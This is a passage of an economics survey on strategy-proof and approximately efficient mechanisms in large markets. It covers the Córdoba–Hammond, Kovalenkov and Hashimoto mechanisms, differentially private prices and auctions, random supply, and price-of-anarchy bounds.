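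If the lower weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the Walrasian price rises to 1.5. But at a price of 1, the same five hundred people still want to buy and the other five hundred still want to sell, so the rule keeps the price at 1. Each seller now offers only 0.2 units of x, while each buyer wants 0.6 and gets 0.2. If every buyer gave a seller another 0.15 units of y for 0.1 more units of x, both would gain about 2 per cent in utility. This forgone gain is the same with a thousand people as with a million. Putting 1.5 in 500th place would only move the inefficiency to the economy with the original weights.

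The rule doesn't use the amounts people want to trade because they could lie about them. If the price rose with the amount buyers demanded, a buyer could lower it by understating her demand. As Barberà and Jackson explain in a passage that Córdoba and Hammond quote, a strategy-proof rule may use only whether each agent wants to buy or sell. An agent who lied about that would end up on the wrong side of the market. Longer lists of prices, which larger populations allow, don't solve the problem. Barberà and Jackson concluded that strategy-proof rules of this kind cannot become even approximately efficient as the economy grows.

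McAfee's mechanism does better partly because its market is simpler. Every trader wants at most one unit, so counting the willing buyers gives the quantity they demand. But the mechanism also violates two of the conditions. Money can leave the group of traders, which breaks resource balance, and the rule is bossy. In the example, the buyer with a value of 8 doesn't trade, yet she could raise the other buyer's payment from 8 to 8.5 by reporting 8.5.

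Tierney found that slightly weakening non-bossiness does not make efficiency attainable. Tierney's version applies only to agents who don't trade. If an agent doesn't trade under either of two reports, switching between them must not affect anyone else. Tierney also required that the outcome vary continuously with preferences and that each agent's report be expressible as a finite list of numbers. With two goods, the remaining rules still confine trade to at most n − 1 fixed prices, although they allow more ways of rationing.

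The condition matters because it rules out using someone who takes no part in a trade to supply the information that sets its price, or to act as a moderator who absorbs any mismatch between supply and demand. Both ideas are central to the mechanism that Córdoba and Hammond published in 1998.

### One group's prices from another group's reports

At an Oxford seminar in the late 1970s, Joseph Stiglitz asked Hammond whether the strategy-proof mechanisms for a continuum of traders had counterparts in large finite economies. Córdoba and Hammond's answer starts from the principle that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each agent receives her favourite trade from a set of options that does not depend on her own report. A designer can therefore remove a trader's incentive to misreport by computing her prices from other people's reports.

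Their mechanism for n + 1 agents works in five steps.

1. It sets one person aside as the balancing agent and divides the other n into two groups of roughly equal size.
2. It finds Walrasian prices for each group separately, as if the other group did not exist.
3. It offers each group the prices of the other group, with a small adjustment and a small transaction fee.
4. Every member of the two groups receives her favourite trade on these terms, according to her report.
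5. The balancing agent takes over whatever imbalance remains. If this would make her worse off than no trade at all, or if she could not supply what is missing, nobody trades.

The fee is quadratic. One good serves as money, and an agent who trades amounts z₂, z₃, … of the other goods pays τ(z₂² + z₃² + …), so small trades are almost free and demand still responds smoothly to prices. Without a fee, no prices could produce a surplus of every good, because each agent would give up goods worth exactly as much as those she takes, and a surplus of one good would require a shortage of another. With the fee, agents together give up more value than they take, and the price adjustment spreads the difference so that every good has an expected surplus.

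The surplus has to be large enough to cover the errors caused by differences between the two groups. Suppose again that people own one unit of each good, and that each person has a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. With 10,000 traders, each group's demand for x at the other group's prices typically differs from its supply by about 60 units. With a million traders, the difference is about 600 units, since it grows with √n.

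Córdoba and Hammond aim for a surplus per head, λₙ, that falls to zero more slowly than these errors per head. If λₙ = 0.1·n^(−1/4), for example, the surplus of each good is about 100 units with 10,000 traders and about 3,200 with a million. The surplus per head falls from 0.01 to about 0.003. Everyone's trades therefore converge to Walrasian trades except those of the balancing agent, who starts with one unit of each good and, with a million traders, ends up with thousands. In this example the errors of the two groups also tend to offset each other, because one group faces too low a price for x and the other too high. Córdoba and Hammond call their estimates crude. A larger λₙ makes failure less likely but keeps the outcome further from the Walrasian one.

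### When lying still pays

An ordinary trader in this mechanism cannot affect her own prices, only whether trade takes place. Suppose she wants so much of some good that the balancing agent would refuse to supply it. If she tells the truth, everybody keeps what they own, but if she reports a smaller demand, the balancing agent may accept, and she gets at least part of what she wanted.

Córdoba and Hammond prove that the probability of such a situation vanishes. When n is large and types are independent draws from the limit distribution, truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium at the profile drawn with probability at least

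1 − δ·n^(−1/2)·(ln n)^(−3/2),

where δ is a constant that depends on the distribution. Going from 100 traders to 10,000 cuts the bound on the probability of failure by a factor of about 28. But the mechanism's designer does not know the distribution, and so cannot turn the bound into a number for a particular market.

This guarantee differs from that of Roberts and Postlewaite, who showed that the gain from a lie becomes small. Here a trader could gain the whole value of trading by lying, but she will almost never have the chance, and to use it she would have to know that trade was about to collapse. Without knowing this, she lowers her expected utility by telling any given lie once the economy is large enough, because the lie usually gets her the wrong bundle and rarely prevents the collapse. Córdoba and Hammond add that her best report converges to the truth if the others are honest, though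 this does not imply that every Bayesian equilibrium converges to truthful reporting.

The mechanism violates two of Barberà and Jackson's conditions. It isn't anonymous, because the balancing agent has a special role and the other agents' trades depend on their group. It is also bossy, because a member of one group can change the other group's prices without changing her own trade. This version also isn't exactly strategy-proof, but it always balances and never makes anybody worse off.

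Two variants make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. In one, the balancing agent may refuse to trade while the others trade anyway, so supply sometimes fails to match demand. Córdoba and Hammond warn that traders who expect this will consider how the designer would ration the missing goods, which could spoil their incentive to be honest. In the other, the balancing agent must trade, even if she ends up worse off than without trade or owes goods she does not have. They think the original version is the least likely to fail. Both variants break down whenever the balancing agent wants to refuse, but in the original, it is usually still true that no single trader can rescue the market by lying.

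### What smoothness is still for

Every version assumes that utility functions are twice continuously differentiable and satisfy a strong form of convexity, and that the set of possible preferences is compact. At the limit distribution, the chosen market-clearing prices must also vary continuously with the economy, and mean demand must respond to prices in a non-degenerate way. Córdoba and Hammond show that in their smooth setting these two conditions on the limit distribution hold generically, on an open and dense set of distributions.

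In Roberts and Postlewaite's theorem, continuity limits how much anyone can gain by lying. Here it serves mainly to keep the two groups' prices similar. Without it, the prices can differ widely. Suppose every buyer values a unit at 1 and every seller has a cost of 0. If one group of a hundred has 51 buyers and 49 sellers, and the other has 49 buyers and 51 sellers, the market-clearing price is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second.

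When the two groups exchange prices, the 51 buyers in the first group pay nothing and the 51 sellers in the second group receive 1 each. (The remaining traders are indifferent, and we assume they stay out.) The goods balance, but there is a deficit of 51 units of money. If traders must keep their trades even when the balancing agent refuses, honesty is still optimal for all of them, but the deficit is about a quarter of a unit per trader. The deficit per trader is just as large in a market of millions whenever one group has more buyers and the other more sellers. Privacy-based mechanisms later added random noise to prices to obtain guarantees without such assumptions about the distribution of preferences.

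### Kovalenkov's simpler mechanisms

A designer can do without two groups by computing a separate price vector for each trader, the one that would clear the market if she were absent. Economists had passed this idea around for years without a known source, so it became known as the "folk" mechanism. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but the quantities bought and sold again do not balance.

In the economy of a thousand people with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the market-clearing price of x is 1. Removing a seller of x raises the price, so each seller faces a price of about 1.0012. Removing a buyer lowers it, so each buyer faces a price of about 0.9988. Everyone gets slightly better terms than the market-clearing price, and together they claim about 0.36 units more of each good than exist. The total shortage is about the same with a million people, so the shortage per person approaches zero as the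 economy grows. The errors are much smaller than with two separate groups because any two traders' prices come from almost the same reports.

In *Simple strategy-proof approximately Walrasian mechanisms*, Kovalenkov (2002) developed strategy-proof mechanisms for finite exchange economies. Their outcomes generically approximate Walrasian ones when the economy is large. Córdoba and Hammond describe an earlier version from 1997. Kovalenkov constructed an example in which the total shortage can be arbitrarily large relative to a bound on individual endowments, even in a large economy, but proved that the shortage per person generically goes to zero.

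A small tax in kind can therefore cover the shortage. The designer takes the same small bundle of goods from every trader, uses it to fill the gaps and throws the rest away. In the example, taking a hundredth of a unit of each good from each of a hundred people raises one unit of each good, more than enough for a shortage of about 0.37. With a million people, a millionth of a unit from each would be enough.

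The tax may leave a trader who gains little from the market worse off than if she had not taken part, though never by more than the tax itself. For any fixed tax rate, the outcome also approaches the Walrasian allocation of an economy with slightly smaller endowments, not that of the original one. Córdoba and Hammond also object that everyone must own a minimum amount of every good. The traders in the earlier two-good examples who own only x could not pay a tax in y. The advantage of the tax is that no trader has to absorb the imbalance of the whole economy and no special fee schedule is needed, which makes the mechanism simpler.

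### Hashimoto's random priority with budgets

Another way to handle a shortage is the random priority mechanism, in which a lottery orders the agents and each in turn takes her favourite bundle from what remains. This is strategy-proof and always feasible, but wasteful, since someone early in the order may take an object she barely values.

Hashimoto (2013), in *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets*, combined the queue with prices. Each agent gets a budget set computed from the others' reports, and the mechanism gives her the best option in it that is still available when her turn comes. The difficulty is that her report may influence what the people ahead of her take, and therefore what is still available to her.

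Hashimoto illustrates this with m identical objects and n = 2m agents. Agent i values an object at αᵢ, her private taste, plus the average of all the agents' signals β about its quality. No mechanism here can be fully efficient and also make honest reporting optimal. Efficiency requires giving the objects to the agents with the highest α, but an agent's cut-off price would then have to include her own signal, and she would misreport that signal to lower the price. The problem disappears with a continuum of agents, because no single signal affects the average. In the finite market, Hashimoto sets agent i's price at ½, the median of α, plus the average of the other agents' signals.

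Suppose there is one object and two agents, both with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Each values the object at 1 and faces a price of 0.9, so whoever is first in the queue buys it and gains 0.1. But agent 1 could report α = 0 and β = 2. Agent 2's price would then rise to 2.5 and the mechanism's estimate of her value only to 1.8, so she would not buy. Agent 1 could then buy the object at 0.9 even when second in the queue.

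Hashimoto blocks this by making an object available to an agent only if the people ahead of her would leave one no matter what she reported. In the example, agent 2 would have bought the object if agent 1 had been honest, so agent 1 cannot get it from second place and gains nothing by lying. The rule sometimes leaves an object unused that somebody would have bought, but this rarely matters in a large market. With 100 agents and signals reported on a scale from 0 to 2, the chance that one agent's signal could change anybody else's decision is about 2 per cent.

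Chance variation in demand causes a larger loss. With 50 objects and 100 agents, the number of agents willing to pay the price typically differs from 50 by about four, or 8 per cent of the objects, so either some objects are left over or some willing buyers get nothing. With 5,000 objects and 10,000 agents, the difference is about 40, or 0.8 per cent of the objects. The loss falls at the same slow rate as it did with the fixed price in the previous section.

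Under certain conditions, the general theorem covers any feasible and incentive-compatible mechanism for a continuum of agents. Random priority with budgets approximates such a mechanism in large finite markets, with payoffs and revenues almost certainly close to those of the continuum. It is feasible and ex post incentive compatible in markets of every size, meaning each agent does best to be honest if the others are, whatever information the agents turn out to have. When values are private, this is the same as strategy-proofness.

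Hashimoto applies the theorem to auctions of several objects and to assignment without money, as when a university allocates courses. In an auction, the approximated outcome is a Walrasian equilibrium of the continuum. Agents may value two objects together at more than the sum of their separate values, even though such preferences often prevent a Walrasian equilibrium from existing in finite markets. This generality requires a non-atomic condition, which limits how concentrated agents' preferences can be at single points. The condition plays a role similar to that of Córdoba and Hammond's smoothness assumptions.

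### What each mechanism gives up

Hashimoto describes Córdoba and Hammond's mechanism as only asymptotically strategy-proof and Kovalenkov's as only asymptotically feasible. His description of Córdoba and Hammond's mechanism fits the original version but not the two variants.

| Mechanism | Is honesty optimal? | Do trades add up? | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Always | Yes for goods, but money may be left over | At most one trade, and the organiser's revenue |
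| Barberà and Jackson's rules | Always | Always | Efficiency, even in the limit |
| Córdoba and Hammond, where a refusal stops all trade | With probability approaching one | Always | Equal treatment, and occasionally honesty |
| Córdoba and Hammond, where the others trade anyway | Always | With probability approaching one | Equal treatment, and occasionally balance |
| Córdoba and Hammond, where nobody may refuse | Always | Always on paper | The balancing agent's protection |
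| Kovalenkov, with the tax | Always | Generically, once the economy is large | A small part of everyone's endowment |
| Hashimoto | Always, if the others are honest | Always, but objects may go unused | Some efficiency at every finite size |

Córdoba and Hammond conjectured that in exchange economies with general convex preferences, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, balance exactly, leave nobody worse off and still approach the Walrasian outcome. Hashimoto's result does not refute this conjecture, because it concerns markets where the objects come from a seller or an institution. The agents there have no endowments to protect, and objects can be left unassigned.

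## Worst-case guarantees from private and random prices, 2007–2016

The mechanisms of the previous section remove a trader's influence on her own prices by computing them from other people's reports. From 2007, computer scientists instead limited that influence by having the mechanism choose its outcome partly at random, so that no single report could change the probability of any outcome by much. This guarantee holds for every profile of preferences, including the one in Watt's economy, where one buyer can push the price from 1 to almost 0. The randomness introduces errors in the outcome, which matter little only if the market is large.

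### Differential privacy

The method comes from research on databases. A hospital that publishes statistics about its patients does not want readers to learn much about any one of them. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave this aim a precise form in 2006. Let M be a mechanism that picks its outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on the reports. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two profiles t and t′ that differ in only one agent's report, and for every set S of outcomes,

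Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person can change the probability of any event by at most about a tenth of its value.

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that such a mechanism also gives people little reason to lie. Let t be the profile in which an agent is honest and t′ the one in which she lies, and let her utility u from the outcome lie between 0 and 1. The lie makes each outcome at most e^ε times as likely, so

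E[u(M(t′))] ≤ e^ε · E[u(M(t))], and therefore

E[u(M(t′))] − E[u(M(t))] ≤ (e^ε − 1) · E[u(M(t))] ≤ e^ε − 1.

At ε = 0.1, no agent can gain more than 0.105 in expectation by misreporting. The expectation is taken only over the mechanism's own random choices, which nobody can know in advance. The bound holds for any number of agents and any distribution of preferences, even if an agent knows everyone else's report. The mechanism is therefore ex post approximately strategy-proof if the designer lets ε go to zero as the market grows.

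The guarantee extends to groups and to combinations of mechanisms. If k agents coordinate their reports, they can change each probability by a factor of at most e^(kε), so no member gains more than e^(kε) − 1. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.35 for three agents, but for seven it exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any gain. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, point out that two ε-private mechanisms applied to the same reports are together 2ε-private, whereas two strategy-proof mechanisms can lose their incentive properties when combined.

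### What the noise costs

Suppose a designer wants to know how many of 10,000 buyers would buy at a certain price. Changing one buyer's report changes this count by at most 1. She can make the count private by adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, which has a density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Shifting this density by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

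The average error is 1/ε, or 10 buyers at ε = 0.1. That is 0.1% of 10,000 buyers but 10% of 100. If each of the 10,000 bought independently with probability 1/2, the true count would typically vary by about 50, so the noise is small compared with the ordinary randomness of a large market.

For a single count, the bound on the gain from lying is about ε and the error per buyer is 1/(εn), so their product is 1/n whatever ε the designer chooses. With 10,000 buyers, she can limit the gain to about 0.01 with an error of 1 per cent, or to about 0.001 with an error of 10 per cent.

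A designer usually needs more than one count because she has to compare prices. If she counts the willing buyers at each of 128 prices, one changed report can affect all 128 counts. To keep the total privacy loss at ε = 0.1, she would have to add noise of scale 1,280 to each count.

McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism often does much better by choosing one price directly. It gives each possible price r a score q(r) and picks r with probability proportional to

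exp(ε·q(r)/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one report can change any score. Prices with high scores are much more likely, but no report changes any probability by a factor of more than e^ε.

Pai and Roth illustrate it with a seller of software who can make copies for nothing and faces n buyers with values between 0 and 1. The score of a price is the revenue it would bring, so Δ = 1. With 100 possible prices and ε = 0.1, their general bound implies that, with probability 95 per cent, revenue is at most 152 below what the best of these prices would bring. If 10,000 buyers have values spread uniformly, the best price brings in 2,500, so the seller loses at most about 6 per cent. With a million buyers the bound is still 152, about 0.06 per cent of the best price's revenue.

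### When every report is nearly optimal

Differential privacy makes honesty nearly optimal by ensuring that no single agent's report has much effect on the outcome, but this makes every lie nearly optimal too. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) raised this objection in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* and showed that the small remaining incentive can favor lying.

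In a version of their example, each of 1,000 buyers values a copy at 0.6 or 1.1, and the seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price of 0.5 or 1. Buyers see the price and then decide whether to buy. A buyer who values a copy at 1.1 will buy at either price but prefers the lower one, which becomes slightly more likely if she reports 0.6. At ε = 0.1 this lie gains her at most about 0.006, but it always gains her something, so reporting 0.6 is a dominant strategy. If all 1,000 buyers value a copy at 1.1 and report 0.6, the price is almost certainly 0.5, and the seller earns half of what a price of 1 would have earned.

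Privacy itself may be another reason to lie. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* notes that people who care about keeping their preferences secret may misreport them when honesty brings so little benefit. (This 2011 paper also discusses ways to make honesty exactly optimal for such people.)

Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding, so that the seller supplies exactly those buyers whose reported value is at least the price. In the example, this makes honesty strictly dominant. Let P be the probability of the high price if a buyer with a value of 1.1 reports 0.6. She gets a copy only at the low price, so her expected utility is 0.6(1 − P). If she is honest, she gets a copy at either price, and the probability of the high price rises to at most 1.051P. Her expected utility is at least 0.6 − 0.5·1.051P, or about 0.6 − 0.53P, which is more than 0.6 − 0.6P. A buyer with a value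 of 0.6 has no reason to exaggerate either, since she would pay 1 whenever the high price came up.

Binding reports alone would not have been enough, because they deter a lie only if the lie has little effect on the price. Nissim and colleagues consider buyers with values of 1/n or slightly more than 1, and a seller who charges either 1/n or 1, whichever earns more. If everybody claims the low value, the price is 1/n. A single high-value buyer who reported honestly would raise the price to 1 and lose almost her whole gain, so it is an equilibrium for every high-value buyer to lie.

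The general mechanism of Nissim and colleagues is a lottery that combines the two elements:

- With probability 1 − q, it runs the exponential mechanism.
- With probability q, it picks an alternative at random, ignoring the reports, and holds each agent to the choice that would be best for her if her report were true.

Suppose a random draw decides the outcome with probability q, and an agent who lies then lowers her expected payoff by at least c. When the draw does not decide, lying gains her less than 2ε. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant if qc ≥ 2ε, provided that each agent's best choice depends only on her own type. As the population size n grows, ε and q can both go to zero, and the outcome falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order √(ln n/n).

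The explicit bound is weak in markets of ordinary size. With the example's values and prices, and a random draw that makes both prices equally likely, c is 0.05. The seller can earn at most 1 from each buyer, and the bound on the revenue lost per buyer is 0.67 with 10,000 buyers and 0.09 with a million. Where payments are possible, they can make honesty exactly optimal. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) does this by adding suitable payments to the exponential mechanism, which remains private.

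The lottery also works only if the number of alternatives does not grow too fast. This condition holds for choosing one price for everybody but not for deciding who gets which good, because every possible list of recipients is a separate alternative.

### Why an allocation cannot be private

Allocation raises a more basic difficulty, since what an agent receives has to depend on what she asked for. Suppose a buyer wants either good x or good y, and both are plentiful. Let a be the probability that she gets x if she asks for x, and b the probability that she gets y if she asks for y. Differential privacy requires

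a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε(1 − a).

Adding the two inequalities gives (a + b)/2 ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1. On average over her two possible tastes, she gets the good she wants at most 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if a coin toss decided. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013) proved a general version of this result in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, which holds even with an unlimited supply of both goods.

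Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced a weaker condition that avoids the problem. A mechanism is ε-jointly differentially private if, for every agent i, any two profiles t and t′ that differ only in her report, and every set S of possible outcomes for the others,

Pr[M(t)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′)₋ᵢ ∈ S],

where M(t)₋ᵢ lists what everybody except i receives. Her own allocation may depend on her report in any way. The others can learn little about her even if they all compare what they received.

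Joint privacy does not by itself give agents a reason to be honest. When supply is plentiful, a mechanism that gives every agent the good she claims to like least is jointly private, but everybody would lie to it. Kearns and colleagues restore the incentive by requiring the outcome to be an equilibrium. In their model, a mediator collects the players' types in a large game and recommends an action to each. If a player's lie can barely change what the others do, and her recommended action is nearly her best response to them, she has little to gain by lying or by ignoring the recommendation. Pai and Roth give the combined bound on her gain as 2ε + α, where α is the most she could gain by departing from the recommendation. In Kearns and colleagues' own model, players can opt out of the mechanism but cannot lie to it.

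Their example of what can go wrong without privacy resembles Watt's. Many people choose between the beach and the mountains, and everyone prefers to be where the others are. Someone who likes mountains gets 10 if everybody goes there and 5 if everybody goes to the beach, and the reverse holds for someone who likes beaches. The mediator sends everybody to the place that the minority likes. If mountain lovers have a majority of one, any of them can claim to like beaches, which sends everybody to the mountains and raises her payoff from 5 to 10. A single report can change where everybody goes, even though no player's own trip affects the others much.

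The same reasoning applies to a market in which the designer publishes differentially private prices and gives each agent her reported demand. As in Roberts and Postlewaite's theorem, a lie can help her only by changing the prices, but here random noise, rather than continuity, limits her influence on them. Since a lie can multiply the probability of any set of prices by at most e^ε, she gains at most e^ε − 1 times the highest utility she could get from trading. The lie also affects what she receives, so a report far from the truth will usually lose her some utility. Kearns and colleagues draw the same contrast with the earlier literature on large markets, whose most general result, by Azevedo and Budish, required a smoothness condition.

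### An ascending auction with noisy counts

Random prices do not always clear the market, and Hsu and colleagues designed an algorithm to keep the resulting errors small. In its simplest version, n buyers each want one unit, there are k types of good with s copies each, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm simulates an ascending auction that Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford described in 1982.

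1. All prices start at zero. The algorithm goes through the buyers in a fixed order. Each buyer without a good bids for the one with the largest difference between her value and its price, or drops out if no good is worth its price to her.
2. A counter for each good keeps a noisy running total of the bids. The price rises by a small step each time the total rises by s − m, where m is a number of copies that the algorithm holds in reserve.
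3. A buyer keeps her good until the counter shows s − m further bids for it. She then loses it and bids again.
4. The auction stops when only a small fraction ρ of the buyers still want to bid.
5. The algorithm publishes the history of prices and bid counts. Each buyer can work out from this history and her own values which good she gets.

The reserve is necessary because, with a noisy counter, slightly more than s − m buyers may keep the same good. The reserve alone would not solve the incentive problem, because one buyer would still be decisive if demand happened to equal s − m. Adding noise prevents anyone from knowing where the decisive point lies.

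Stopping early limits each buyer to about 8/(αρ) bids, where α is the price step, regardless of n and k. If buyers had to bid until the end, one buyer might appear many times in the counters of all k goods, and the algorithm would need more noise to hide her. The counters also need less noise because they add up a few noisy subtotals instead of making a fresh noisy count after every bid.

The published history is differentially private, and each buyer's good depends only on this history and her own values, so the allocation is jointly private. Hsu and colleagues call this result the billboard lemma because the mechanism could post the history on a billboard.

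### How many copies the auction needs

For any α > 0, the allocation has a total value of at least OPT − αn with high probability, where OPT is the highest value possible. The auction loses value in three ways. Some buyers are still waiting when it stops, others hold a good that is slightly worse for them than another at the final prices, and some reserved copies may go unused. The guarantee requires

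s ≥ (1/(α³ε)) × a factor that grows with powers of ln n, ln k and ln(1/α).

The cube arises because each buyer may bid up to about 1/α² times, so the error in each counter is of order 1/(α²ε). The reserve has to cover that error without exceeding a fraction α of the supply. Halving the permitted loss therefore requires about eight times as many copies.

The constants in the theorem are enormous. With 10,000 buyers, ten goods, α = ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the explicit formula requires about 600 billion copies of each good, although 10,000 copies would be enough to give every buyer her favourite. The formula requires fewer copies than there are buyers only when there are trillions of buyers. The theorem establishes how the required supply grows, and Hsu and colleagues did not try to make the constants small.

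The algorithm also works for buyers who want bundles, if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the prices of some goods never makes a buyer give up a good whose price has not changed. A buyer who wants a left shoe only together with a right one violates this condition, because she drops the left shoe when the right one becomes too expensive. The condition is hard to avoid in a method based on prices, since without it market-clearing prices for indivisible goods may not exist. If no buyer wants more than b units, the loss is at most αnb.

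Hsu and colleagues proved that every jointly private mechanism with this welfare guarantee needs a supply of at least order 1/√α. Their proof uses many small groups of buyers, each with two goods of its own and s copies of each good. One buyer in the group values one of the goods at 1. The other s buyers all want the same one of the two goods, chosen at random, and each values it at only 1/(4s).

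If the main buyer wants the other good, all s of them can have what they want, but if he wants the same good, one of them has to give way. They could then infer his taste by comparing what they received. Joint privacy forbids this, so a jointly private mechanism must make mistakes in some groups. The resulting loss is at least about 0.03 per buyer when s = 1 and 0.0006 when s = 10, however many groups there are.

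The lower bound is far below the number of copies the algorithm needs. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 10 copies, while the algorithm needs on the order of 10 million, even ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

The prices in this algorithm only coordinate the allocation, and nobody pays them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge sacrificing some incentive properties. If a good is free, a buyer can claim to value her favourite good at 1 and keep bidding on it after an honest buyer would have switched to another.

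Charging the final prices would largely solve this. A buyer's gain from lying would be at most about e^ε − 1 + α, plus the probability that she is still waiting when the auction stops. That probability is small for the average buyer but could be large for a particular one. A seller can create the reserve by holding back some of her stock, but in an exchange economy the traders would have to give up part of their endowments, as they do under Kovalenkov's tax.

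Later authors extended joint privacy to many other matching and optimisation problems. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), these extensions all assume that the agents' values are known at the start. The paper compares ways of learning them. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) uses the exponential mechanism for trade between buyers and sellers, and proves both positive and impossibility results.

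### Random supply

The randomness can also come from the quantity for sale. Swinkels used this idea in 2001 for auctions of a single good, and Richard Cole and Yixin Tao extended it to several goods in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*. They assume that, whatever the supply of the other goods, each possible number of copies of a good has probability at most 1/L, so a larger L means a more uncertain supply.

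A short argument shows why this protects prices when there is one good, each buyer wants one unit and the price lies between 0 and 1. Fix the bids of everybody except one buyer, and let p(r) be the price that would clear the market without her if there were r units. Whatever she reports, the price with r units lies between p(r) and p(r − 1), because the most she can do is take one unit away from the others. The differences p(r − 1) − p(r) add up to at most 1 over all r, and each value of r has a probability of at most 1/L. Her report can therefore change the expected price by at most

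Σᵣ Pr(r) · [p(r − 1) − p(r)] ≤ 1/L.

She can gain no more than this by lying, whatever the others bid. In an economy like Watt's, the price still jumps from 1 to 0 at one level of supply, but supply is very unlikely to be exactly at that level.

If each of 10,000 potential units is available with probability 1/2, L is about 125 and the gain is at most 0.008. A designer who knows the supply could create the uncertainty by withholding a random number of units. If she withholds between 0 and 199 units, with each number equally likely, the gain is at most 0.005 and she withholds about 100 units on average. She would have to withhold twice as many to halve the limit. A noisy count has the same trade-off, since halving ε doubles the error.

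With several goods, one more copy of a good can change all the prices. Cole and Tao count the supply levels at which the prices would move by more than a given amount, and show that there are few enough that their total probability is small. Their argument requires gross substitutes and a limit on the number of units each buyer wants.

### Smoothness in price-of-anarchy theory

Cole and Tao's main theorem concerns welfare in equilibrium, when bidders may all be lying. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means that strategic behaviour does no harm. Computer scientists usually bound it with an inequality that they call smoothness. In an auction, with v for true values and b for bids, it takes the form

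Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ (1 − δ)·OPT − R(b) for all v and b,

where R(b) is the seller's revenue and the left side adds up what each bidder would get by switching to honesty alone. In equilibrium no bidder can gain by switching, so the bidders' actual utilities add up to at least as much as the left side. Adding the revenue to both sides shows that welfare is at least (1 − δ)·OPT.

This smoothness inequality is unrelated to the smoothness conditions elsewhere in the literature on large markets, which make prices respond gradually to small changes in the economy. It can hold even if prices jump, and it does not imply that honesty is nearly optimal. Babaioff and colleagues proved in *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) that the price of anarchy of any Walrasian mechanism is at most 4 when goods are gross substitutes and nobody bids more than her true value. This bound allows a loss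 of up to three quarters of the possible welfare.

Their ban on overbidding excludes "bullying" equilibria. Suppose one object is for sale at the second-highest bid. A bidder who values it at 1 bids 100, and a bidder who values it at 50 bids zero. The first bidder gets the object for nothing, and neither can gain by changing her bid alone. The same thing can happen with n objects, n bullies and n victims, so a larger auction is not necessarily more efficient. Random supply makes bullying risky, because if there are fewer objects than bullies, the bullies who win pay 100 for something they value at 1.

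Feldman and colleagues (2015) adapted the smoothness inequality to large markets, with a δ that goes to zero as the market grows. Cole and Tao obtained a similar result under the weaker assumption that values are bounded on average. If the supply of each good follows a binomial distribution with N trials and a probability of 1/2, the share of welfare lost in any equilibrium is at most of order (ln N)/√N. This holds when the number of goods and the limit on each bidder's demand are fixed and average welfare per bidder does not go to zero. The explicit bound is again useful only in very large markets. With one good, single-unit demands and values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, it guarantees nothing for 10,000 bidders, but limits the loss to about 31 per cent for a million bidders and about 5 per cent for a hundred million.

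Cole and Tao needed no randomness for Fisher markets, in which buyers have fixed budgets and no use for leftover money. Their measure of market size, L, is now the total of all budgets divided by the largest one. With m goods, the price of anarchy is at most e^(m/L). For five goods and buyers with equal budgets, the loss is at most about 5 per cent with 100 buyers and 0.5 per cent with 1,000.

These guarantees are much stronger for small markets because a budget limits a buyer's influence. If there is one unit of each good, a good's price equals the total that buyers spend on it. Cole and Tao show that a buyer who switches to honest reporting then raises no price by more than the largest budget. The result requires gross substitutes and utility that doubles when a buyer gets twice as much of everything. It does not extend to buyers who want goods only in fixed proportions. With such buyers,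 the price of anarchy can be at least the number of goods even in large markets, so with five goods an equilibrium may provide only a fifth of the welfare that honest reports would.

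## Full support and smooth prices in Azevedo, Weyl and White, 2013

Differentially private prices leave agents little to gain from misreporting, whatever the others report, but the noise makes the prices inaccurate unless the market is very large. A designer who prefers ordinary market-clearing prices must instead make an assumption about preferences. The continuity condition of Roberts and Postlewaite restricts preferences only indirectly, through prices. In *Walrasian equilibrium in large, quasilinear markets*, Azevedo, Weyl and White (2013) put a condition directly on preferences, called full support, which makes the market-clearing price unique.

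One use Azevedo, Weyl and White had in mind for their result was industrial organisation, where models of firms that choose quantities need prices to be well-defined functions of those quantities. They proved no theorem on incentives, but the continuity that Roberts and Postlewaite needed follows from a unique price in only a few more steps.

### Any preferences over bundles

The model has G indivisible goods and money. Each buyer consumes zero or one unit of each good, and utility is quasilinear. A buyer's type lists her value for every non-empty bundle, so it has 2^G − 1 numbers, or seven if there are three goods. These numbers can be anything, so one buyer of used car parts may have no use for part 1 without part 2, while another needs parts 2 and 3 together with either part 10 or part 11.

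An economy consists of a distribution η of types across a continuum of buyers and a per-buyer supply q of each good, between 0 and 1. It doesn't matter who owns the goods at the start, because buyers have enough money and their demand does not depend on their wealth.

Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1977 that indivisible goods can make total demand jump even in a continuum economy, since a tiny fall in the price of a house may bring it within many people's budgets at once. Quasilinear utility rules out these jumps because budgets do not limit what people can buy.

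### Charlie and Sonia

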